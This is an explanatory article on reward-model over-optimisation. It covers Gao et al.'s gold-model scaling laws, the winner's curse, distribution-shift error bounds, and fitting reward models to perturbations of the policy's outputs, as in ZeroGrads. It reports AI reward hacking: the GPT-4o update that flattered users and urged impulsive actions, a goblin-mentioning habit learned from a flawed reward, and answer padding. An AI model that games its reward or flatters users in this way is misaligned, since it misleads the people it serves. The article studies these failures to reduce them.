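# Fitting a reward model to perturbations of the policy's own outputs to reduce over-optimisation

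## Learned rewards and what over-optimisation means

Many machine-learning systems learn from a score that another such system produces. The system being trained, the *policy*, takes an input and produces an output, such as a reply to a question, a picture, an outline of the heart on an ultrasound scan or a robot's next movement. Its developers care about the *true reward*, the actual quality of that output. Measuring it usually takes an expert's judgement or a real test, which is impractical to repeat millions of times. So developers build a *reward model*, a network (or a language model with a grading prompt) that predicts the true reward, and they train the policy on its prediction, the *proxy reward*.

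*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. One remedy is to fit the reward model to perturbations of the policy's own outputs. Developers alter the policy's current outputs in many small ways, obtain true-reward labels for the altered versions and refit the reward model to them. They hope this will make the reward model accurate in the region of outputs the policy is about to enter. The method has no standard name and appears separately in computer graphics, medical imaging and language-model training.

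One example in text is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. GPT-4o was the policy and its replies were the outputs. The true reward was something like how well a reply served the person who asked, and the proxy reward was, in part, how much that person would approve of it. These differ because users sometimes approve of agreement that doesn't serve them. Offline tests had generally looked good and the small group of users in the trial had liked the model, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. The company attributes the problem to several changes in combination, including the new reward signal.

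In image generation, the policy turns a written prompt into a picture, and the reward model predicts which pictures people will prefer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an example in which a generator trained on one such reward model, *HPSv3*, was prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball and added a person. HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score, which is the proxy reward. Anyone who checked the picture against the prompt would mark it down, and that judgement is the true reward.

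### Two ways to fit a reward model

The most direct way to train a reward model is regression. Developers collect outputs with numerical scores and adjust the reward model r to shrink the average of (r(x, y) − s)², where x is the input, y the output and s its score. If the labels are only "right" or "wrong", developers usually replace the squared error with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this version for models that predict whether the solution to a maths problem is correct.

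People are often bad at giving consistent scores and better at saying which of two things they prefer. The second method therefore works from pairs. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, which sets the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A lead of one point means that the judge picks y₁ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training then minimises, on average over the labelled pairs, the loss

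L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero, and its score for a single output means little by itself.

Most language-model and image reward models use this loss. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one fitted to about five million human votes on pairs of images from more than 100 generators.

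### Training the policy on the proxy reward

A policy that simply maximised the proxy reward could wander anywhere. The standard objective therefore charges it for moving away from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs drawn from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. A large β makes the penalty weak. (Some authors write β where this formula has 1/β, which reverses its meaning.)

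This problem has an exact solution, the *exponential tilt*:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. It becomes (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*), the first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The new policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its score. If β is 1, an output that scores two points above another becomes about 7 times more likely relative to it; if β is 5, about 22,000 times. An output that the reference policy produces once in a million tries can become common if β times its extra score reaches about 14, whether or not it deserves that extra score.

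Small but consistent reward errors also add up. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored replies containing the creatures above replies to the same problem without them. After GPT-5.1's release, the word "goblin" became about 2.75 times as frequent in ChatGPT's replies. Nobody has fitted the tilt to this case, but a score bonus that equals 1 when multiplied by β would make a rare word roughly 2.7 times as frequent.

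For a language model, nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible reply. Practical methods approximate the tilt or aim at something close to it:

- *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) samples outputs from a recent version of the policy, makes those that scored better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that the policy cannot change too much at once.
- *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) does much the same, but judges each output against other outputs sampled for the same input, which removes the need for a separate network to estimate the expected score.
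- *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to preference pairs, using the tilt formula in reverse to treat the policy's own probabilities as rewards.
- *Best-of-N* trains nothing: it draws N outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

The KL penalty is optional in several of these, and Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now leave it out.

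### The gold-model experiment

Over-optimisation can appear within a single training run. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an image generator trained on HPSv2, a predecessor of HPSv3, whose scores kept rising even as its images began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Tracking the effect requires the true reward at every stage of training, and that many human labels are expensive.

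Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labelling by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. Its scores determined the preferred output in each of 100,000 pairs. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimised a language model against each one, using best-of-N and PPO. Then they scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model and plotted both scores against KL distance from the starting policy.

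The proxy score went on climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they found that two formulas described the gold score well:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β d)
- reinforcement learning (PPO): R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, different for each method, and this β is unrelated to the one in the tilt. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how fast the improvement diminishes. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The PPO curve turns over later and more gently, at d = exp(α/β − 1). The PPO formula cannot be right very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000.

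One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers from the policy, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of a hundred, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The example shows that results on individual questions are noisy and that the gold model can be wrong too. The experiment also doesn't measure any gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want.

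Larger proxies did better. Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For PPO, one value of α fit every size, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL distance. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy started from a better position but peaked at almost the same KL distance.

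With the KL penalty, training settled closer to the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, but only better labels or a better reward model can correct those scores.

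All of this dates from 2022 and from models of the GPT-3 generation. Later work has kept the basic picture and qualified it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that for best-of-N and a family of similar methods, under fairly mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then recover, so an imperfect proxy need not produce a rise followed by a fall. It often does, though, even where the true reward is easy to check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that best-of-N selection first raises and then lowers accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as N grows.

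In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addressed the open question about data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M or of the KL budget K, whichever is smaller. On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, because a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one invites over-optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The evidence that the gain grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the best scores about as well as its square root did (R² of 0.990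 against 0.992), although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

The theory assumes that the labelled pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards, and that each output's reward is independent of every other's, so a label on one output gives no information about a similar one. Perturbation methods drop the first assumption and rely on the second being false. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection of preferences to future work.

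Terminology is loose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, reward gaming and specification gaming among the related terms, and many authors use "reward hacking" for everything described above. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves on the proxy even on held-out inputs, but the proxy is the wrong thing to improve.

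### Where the labels come from

Data are *on-policy* if the current version of the policy produced them and *off-policy* if they came from anything else, such as an earlier version, another model or a human writer. Each update changes the policy, so outputs that were on-policy before the update become slightly off-policy after it. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the outputs the reward model learned from and those the policy now produces.

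A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the policy's output, input or weights that produces altered outputs close to its current ones. *Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns outlining the heart in ultrasound images, changes the brightness and contrast of the input scan and adds random noise to the network's weights. The resulting outputs are still related to the policy, but they aren't ordinary samples from it.

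Such data is useful for correcting a reward model because each altered output gets its own label. Plain data augmentation looks similar but has a different purpose. The image reward model with five million votes was also trained on images with randomly altered colours and added noise, but these kept their original human votes, to make the score insensitive to such changes.

*Recalibration* here means correcting the reward model with true-reward labels for outputs from a chosen region. This is different from reducing *calibration error*, the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. For example, if a model assigns each output in a set a 90% chance of being correct, but only 70% are correct, its calibration error on that set is 20 percentage points.

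A reward model can be miscalibrated without being exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks every output correctly, so best-of-N cannot exploit it, and in the exponential tilt the constant cancels against Z(x). Gao and colleagues made a similarly harmless change, which they call "recalibration". After their experiments, they rescaled their proxies' scores to match the gold model's confidence, which left the best-of-N results unchanged because the outputs stayed in the same order. A reward model can also have almost no calibration error on average and still badly overrate a handful of outputs, which optimisation will find.

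## Why a reward model that fits its data can still be exploited

Suppose an output is a single number a, and its true reward is h(a) = 2a − a². The reward climbs from zero at a = 0 to a peak of 1 at a = 1, then falls, passing zero again at a = 2 and reaching −3 at a = 3. The developers don't know this formula. Their policy currently produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so they label a great many of those and fit a straight line by least squares:

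r(a) = 1.6a + 0.027.

This reward model is excellent by the usual standards. Its error on the labelled range never exceeds 0.027, and it explains 99.6% of the variation in the true reward there. But the proxy reward keeps rising at the same rate as a increases, so a policy trained on it keeps increasing a. This improves the output until a = 1, where the true reward peaks. At a = 3, the proxy reward is 4.83 and the true reward is −3.

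The overestimate is

r(a) − h(a) = (a − 0.2)² − 0.013,

so it grows with the squared distance from the middle of the data. The slope that pulls the policy along, always 1.6, is the slope of the true reward (2 − 2a) plus the slope of the error (2a − 0.4). At a = 0.2 all of it comes from the true reward. At a = 1 all of it comes from the error.

Answer length can be exploited in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model fitted to their choices may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy then pads its answers well past the point where length helps the reader.

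Three things go wrong in the example. The policy leaves the range where the developers have labels, so the proxy has to extrapolate. A straight line cannot match a parabola everywhere, however many labels it is fitted to. The optimiser moves towards the outputs where the proxy is highest, which tend to be outputs where the proxy is too high. These problems usually occur together, but each can do damage without the others.

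### Extrapolation beyond the data

Fitting a parabola instead of a line isolates the effect of extrapolation. If the labels were perfect, three of them would determine h exactly and the policy could safely move to any value of a. But suppose each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 labels between 0 and 0.4, the fitted curve is typically off by about 0.015 in the middle of the data and by about 6.6 at a = 3. Reducing the error at a = 3 to 0.1 would take around 430,000 labels from the original range, whereas adding one label at a = 3 would reduce it about as much.

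A general bound describes how errors grow as the policy moves. Let D be the distribution of input–output pairs that the reward model learned from, P the distribution that the policy now produces, and e the error, proxy minus true reward. Then

E_P[e] = E_D[(P/D) · e] ≤ √E_D[(P/D)²] · √E_D[e²].

The equality just reweights the data to look like the policy's outputs, and the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average under D of (P/D − 1)², which makes E_D[(P/D)²] equal to 1 + χ². So

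mean error under the policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the data.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on learned human preferences.

Suppose that 1% of the labelled outputs are poems, and that after training half of the policy's outputs are poems, while the distributions of poems and of other replies each stay the same. Then 1 + χ² is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, or about 25, and its square root is about 5. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its data could therefore be off by up to about 0.5 on average under the new policy. A model that scores other replies perfectly and overrates every poem by 1 nearly reaches this limit, since its root-mean-square error on the data is exactly 0.1 and its mean error under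 the new policy is 0.5.

The bound requires D to give some probability to everything the policy produces. The quadratic example fails this condition because no label lies beyond 0.4, so the bound is infinite. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the condition formally holds, but the ratio P/D can still be extremely large. If D and P are bell curves of the same width, the factor √(1 + χ²) equals e raised to the KL distance between them. At 5 nats (natural-log units), the factor is about 150. For any pair of distributions, the factor is at least e raised to half the KL distance. A KL penalty that looks moderate can therefore allow a very large amplification of error, although the bound is a worst case and the real error may be much smaller.

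Tang and colleagues also split the factor into the product of two parts, one for the inputs and one for the policy's outputs. The mismatches therefore compound if users ask about different things than the annotators saw and the policy has also changed its style. New preference data can help by reducing the error on D and by moving D closer to P, but Tang and colleagues don't show how to divide a labelling budget between these two aims.

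The optimiser chooses the policy after the reward model has been fitted, and may choose one for which the bound is poor. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the same quantity, 1 + χ², to measure *coverage*, which is how well the data represent a policy's outputs. Methods that simply maximise a reward model fitted to old data generally need data that cover every policy the optimiser might choose, while methods that lower uncertain scores can work with data that cover one good policy.

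It is also easy to construct a useless reward model with low error. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and D produces an output from some worthless set once in 10,000 draws. A reward model that scores the outputs in this set slightly above 1 and everything else correctly has a root-mean-square error of about 0.01 on the data, but the policy that maximises its score produces only worthless outputs. The construction works for any error tolerance if some bad outputs are rare enough in the data.

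A small enough root-mean-square error does limit exploitation when there are finitely many outputs, but the error may have to be very small. If D gives each output a probability of at least p, no single error can exceed the root-mean-square error divided by √p, and maximising the proxy loses at most twice that much true reward. With a million equally likely outputs, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way would require a root-mean-square error of no more than 0.00005.

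### A reward model that cannot fit everywhere

In the quadratic example, more labels from the same range would not change the line, because it is already the best fit for that range. The best fit depends on the range, and around a = 3 it is a line that slopes steeply downwards.

Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), are among the researchers who had already linked over-optimisation to distribution shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the point about the line into a general argument. Write L(θ; π) for the average preference loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of outputs from policy π. Developers fit the reward model to pairs from the starting policy π₁. As the number of labels grows without limit, the fitted model does as well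 on π₁ as the parameters θ° that minimise L(θ; π₁). After some training the policy is π₂, and the parameters that would describe human preferences best on its outputs are θ*, which minimise L(θ; π₂). By definition,

L(θ°; π₂) ≥ L(θ*; π₂).

The two sides generally agree only while π₂ is still π₁. After the first update, the reward model is generally an *inconsistent* estimator of θ*, meaning that it fails to approach θ* however much data it receives. The direction in which it pushes the policy is generally inconsistent too. Training may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels and training steps.

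The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent the true reward. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies and the gap would vanish in the limit. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it generally can't, which seems reasonable for human judgement. The inequality also doesn't give the size of the gap. Their remedy reweights the old labels towards the new policy's outputs, but they don't claim that this guarantees the best policy.

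A misfit of this kind can do damage even when the optimiser stays within the labelled range. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives the example of a treatment dose t between 0 and 1 whose benefit rises linearly to a maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data from randomly chosen doses fits a line through the origin. If t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum benefit is 1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.06. The line is highest at t = 1, so the analyst picks that dose and expects a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit is zero. All the serious errors lie in the last hundredth of the range, so they barely affect the average error, but the optimiser chooses a dose there because the predicted benefit is highest.

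The argument is weaker for modern reward models, which are large neural networks and can represent far more than a straight line. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score fell later with larger proxies. But Bastani and colleagues show that the right model class isn't enough when data are finite. Flexible models need *regularisation*, a preference for simpler or smaller predictions that prevents them from fitting noise. Regularisation pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce, which is also a systematic error. It can make a bad option look good, for example when the option's true value is well below zero. In a second constructed example, using a regularised linear model, they obtain arbitrarily large false gains even though the model class contains the truth. Both examples are deliberately artificial, and they don't measure how large the effect is in any particular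 reward model.

### Selection of positive errors

A reward model can be right on average for every kind of output and still mislead an optimiser. Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. If best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of 10 outputs, that output has an average score of 2.2 and an average true quality of 1.1. For N = 100 the figures are 3.5 and 1.8, and for N = 1,000 they are 4.6 and 2.3. On average, half of the gain in score is error, because choosing the highest score favours outputs whose quality the reward model overestimates as well as outputs that are better.

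Economists and statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or the *optimizer's curse*. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that propose and test changes to themselves, the overstatement for the best of K candidates is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. (The formula has one more term, for errors shared by all the candidates, which is zero if the final choice uses fresh tests.) κ grows slowly. By a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* uses, it never exceeds √(2 log K) and gets close to it for large K.

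A rule that accepts only changes that look like improvements makes the bias worse when most proposed changes are harmful. If a change does harm e and its effect is measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e, the measurement is correct on average over all trials. In the trials where the change is accepted, the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average.

This simple kind of selection makes the proxy overstate progress, but it doesn't produce over-optimisation. In the bell-curve example, the true quality of the winner keeps rising with N. For it to fall, the errors must be distributed so that the very highest scores belong mostly to bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this for questions with right and wrong answers. At large N, the result depends on whether the upper tail of the scores extends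 further for correct answers or for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers can score lower on average and still get the top score if their scores vary more.

Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This reward model ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about two times in three. Best-of-N then chooses a correct answer with these probabilities:

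| N | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 11% |

There may be good reason to expect this pattern, because bad answers come in more varieties than good ones and annotators have probably seen fewer examples of each variety. The reward model's errors on bad answers are therefore likely to be larger.

The density-ratio bound also covers best-of-N, because choosing the top scorer changes the distribution of outputs. If no scores tie, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), so at N = 1,000 the mean error on the selected outputs can be up to 22 times the root-mean-square error before selection. In the first bell-curve example, the ratio was only 2.3. It would reach 22 only if the errors were concentrated among the very top scores.

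The effect of a reward error also depends on whether the error is fresh each time or fixed. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. If every reward carries fresh random noise with a mean of zero, independent of the output, the update still points in the right direction on average. The noise only makes the update less steady, which more samples can fix. A systematic error adds its own gradient, which pushes the policy towards a higher average error however many samples are used. A trained reward model's errors are systematic because it gives the same output the same wrong score every time. Even errors that began as random noise in the labels become fixed once training ends.

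For the same reason, a second reward model doesn't necessarily expose the problem. Choosing with one model and evaluating with another, trained on separate data, removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from random noise, but not the errors that both models share. Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of evaluation in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, built so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluation with predictive models still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%, in line with the 22–75% in published studies of real programmes. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the groups behind those studies established gains by a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model.

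### Errors that do no harm

Many errors never matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify them by their effect on policy-gradient training. Their starting point is how fast an output gains ground. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, an output's *logit* (the number that the policy turns into a probability) changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the policy's current average proxy reward).

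The policy therefore becomes less likely to produce outputs that score below average. It makes little difference whether the reward model gives a bad answer −0.9 or −0.5, as long as both scores are below average. The error does matter when the reward model scores an excellent output below average, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

Errors on very improbable outputs are also harmless for a while, since the rate is proportional to the probability. This is consistent with the exponential tilt, under which a one-in-a-million output can become common, because the tilt describes where training would end up, whereas Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited time. The initial probability their result allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Under their more general formula, an output can also gain probability by resembling others that score well, so an improbable output that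 resembles common ones may not stay improbable.

Some errors in a reward model even speed up learning. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. At the start, the mediocre output's logit rises almost 90 times as fast as the best output's. The policy soon produces the mediocre output nearly every time. By then its average reward is close to 0.8, its updates are tiny, and the best output is rarer than when training began. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

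The same mechanism makes some modest errors harmful. If a bad but common output receives a middling score, the policy can get stuck on it even though the reward model still ranks the best output first. Checking whether the highest-scoring output is good would not reveal this error.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single input and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both. In other cases, giving half the reward for each worked better.

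These results affect how developers should test reward models. The usual measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model puts the better output first, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues' alternative doesn't count a mistake if the worse outputs all score below the policy's average, because the policy probably wouldn't move towards them. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward, and compared how well the two measures predicted the improvement in true reward. The new measure usually did better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

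## Fitting the reward model to perturbations of the current prediction

In the quadratic example, the policy went wrong because it kept following a line the developers had fitted between 0 and 0.4. After each short step, they could instead label outputs around the policy's new position and fit a new line before allowing another step. Each line would be wrong far from its data, but the policy would have a new one before it got there.

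### The procedure

For a single input, one round goes as follows:

1. Run the policy to get its current output a. This costs no more than ordinary use.
2. Draw N altered outputs b₁, …, b_N around a, for example by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the *radius* of the perturbations. (Some methods centre them on a known correct answer instead.) Adding noise is cheap, but it can create outputs that no policy would ever produce, and labels on those are of little use.
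3. Obtain the true reward sⱼ of each altered output. This is usually the main expense. The step fails if noise in the labels hides the differences between nearby outputs, or if every altered output gets the same label.
4. Fit the reward model r by minimising the sum of wⱼ · (r(bⱼ) − sⱼ)², where the weight wⱼ = exp(−|bⱼ − a|² / 2σ²) falls with distance from a. For a small network this takes moments, and for a large language model it can take hours. A model that is too flexible for N labels will fit their noise.
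5. Update the policy to raise r, but only by a limited distance. This is cheap, and it fails if the limit is too loose.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy. The total number of labels is N times the number of rounds, unless old labels remain useful.

The weights in step 4 matter for labels from elsewhere, such as earlier rounds. Outputs drawn from the Gaussian in step 2 already cluster around a, so weighting them by the same Gaussian again would shrink the effective radius to σ/√2. If the labels are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss replaces the squared error. In practice, developers run the procedure on many inputs at once and fit one reward model to all of them.

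In the quadratic example, a line fitted to outputs spread evenly on both sides of a has a slope of exactly 2 − 2a, the slope of the true reward at a. The curved part of the reward lowers both ends of the range equally, so it doesn't tilt the line. Suppose each update moves a by 0.25 times the fitted slope:

| Current a | Fitted slope | Next a | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
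| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The policy approaches the true peak at 1, halving its distance each time. The proxy still overstates every gain by a third, but this no longer makes the policy overshoot the peak, because each new line has the correct slope at the new position.

With a step size of 2 instead of 0.25, refitting doesn't help. The first update goes from 0.2 to 0.2 + 2 × 1.6 = 3.4, where the true reward is −4.76. The line predicted a gain of 5.12, but the true reward falls by 5.12. The next line correctly slopes downwards, but the same update rule then moves the policy to −6.2. With step size η, each update multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − 2η, so the procedure converges only if η is between 0 and 1.

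The gains in the table also shrink from round to round because the policy is nearing the peak. Wang and colleagues describe diminishing gains when developers repeatedly retrain language models' reward models on new human feedback, although the causes there may differ.

### The localised loss in ZeroGrads

The clearest mathematical statement of the idea comes from computer graphics. A renderer turns a description of a scene into a picture, and the task is to find the description whose picture matches a given target. Many renderers provide no gradients, or only useless ones. A woven wicker surface, for example, has a whole number of stakes, so changing the setting from 7.2 to 7.3 doesn't change the picture. *ZeroGrads* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2024) fits a small neural network to the error for descriptions near the current one and uses the network's gradient instead.

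There is usually no separate policy here. The scene description is itself what they optimise, so it plays the part of the policy's current output a. The true reward h is minus the difference between the rendered picture and the target, and the network is the reward model r, with parameters φ. In these terms (their own version minimises an error, which only flips the sign), the network minimises

L(φ) = ∫ λ(b; a) · (h̄(b) − r(b; φ))² db, where h̄(b) = ∫ κ(t) h(b − t) dt.

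The integral in L runs over all possible scene descriptions b. The factor λ is a Gaussian centred on the current description a, so the loss depends mostly on errors near a. This lets a small network use its limited capacity to fit the region that affects the next update. As a moves, the Gaussian moves with it and the loss changes.

The second integral smooths the true reward, replacing its value at b with an average over nearby values. The factor κ is another Gaussian, which Fischer and Ritschel make 15% as wide as λ. Smoothing turns a jump in the reward into a slope. Suppose the reward is 0 below a = 1 and 1 above it, as in a pass/fail test. At a = 0.8 the true slope is zero. Smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the slope there 0.54, which points towards the pass mark. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the slope is practically zero because almost none of the average comes from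 beyond 1.

Computing the smoothed reward h̄(b) exactly would take many renderings for every b, but fitting r needs only one. Averaged over t, the squared error (r(b) − h(b − t))² equals (r(b) − h̄(b))² plus the variance of h(b − t). That variance doesn't depend on φ, so fitting r to single renderings gives the same gradient on average as fitting it to h̄. This works for squared error but not for losses such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fischer and Ritschel also draw b from λ instead of drawing it uniformly and weighting the results, which avoids rendering scenes that would get almost no weight.

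Each iteration therefore renders a few altered scenes, takes three gradient steps on the network and then takes one step on the scene. Problems with a few numbers to optimise generally needed two renderings per iteration, and the largest needed 20. Measuring the slope separately in each direction would instead take two renderings for every number in the description, or 393,216 renderings per step for a picture texture with 196,608 numbers.

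The method keeps no old samples, but the network keeps its weights from one iteration to the next, so earlier renderings still influence its predictions. In *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020) optimise the settings of physics simulators. They store every simulation and, after each step, train their surrogate on all those within the radius of the new settings. Reusing old simulations helped their method reach the minimum sooner and kept it from drifting away afterwards.

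Fischer and Ritschel tested their design by removing parts of it. On eight tasks, they ran the full method until it had removed 95% of the error and then compared the errors of the alternatives at the same iteration. The results are multiples of the full method's error:

| Version | Rendering | Modelling | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No smoothing of the reward | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
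| Samples from the whole range, not just nearby | 12.3 | 613.4 | 22.4 |
| Quadratic function instead of a network | 8.9 | 792.4 | 16.3 |
| Slope measured in each direction, no model | 24.5 | 654.3 | 10.2 |
| Slope estimated from random perturbations, no model | 11.0 | 323.6 | 3.3 |

The third row is the most relevant because it changes only where the samples come from. Local sampling made a large difference. Explicit smoothing made only a small one, partly because the network already smooths what it fits. The sizes of the ratios are hard to interpret. If the full method has 5% of its initial error left, a method that made no progress should be only 20 times worse. The larger ratios must therefore come from runs that ended up worse than they started, or from a different calculation.

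On larger problems, Fischer and Ritschel gave every method the same number of evaluations. In one, they optimised the 35,152 weights of a network that draws a handwritten digit. Their method converged, but the version that estimates slopes from random perturbations without a model did not. In another, they moved the 2,562 corners of a three-dimensional mesh, and both methods found the shape, with final errors of 0.0013 and 0.0018.

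The method failed when it had to choose the furniture in a room and also position it to match a photograph. It could reduce the pixel error by pushing objects out of the frame, and it never recovered after doing so. The label was part of the problem, because a layout can have a smaller pixel error without being better. Even a reward model that matched the label perfectly near the current prediction would have led the method to push objects out of the frame.

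*ZeroGrads* compares nearby samples with samples from everywhere, but the network keeps learning in both cases. An older paper, *Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019), compares a reward model that follows the policy with one that stays fixed. They trained classifiers to do well on measures such as the misclassification rate, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They fitted one network to the measure on randomly generated predictions, then froze it. They fitted another on the classifier's current predictions, alternating ten steps on this network with three on the classifier.

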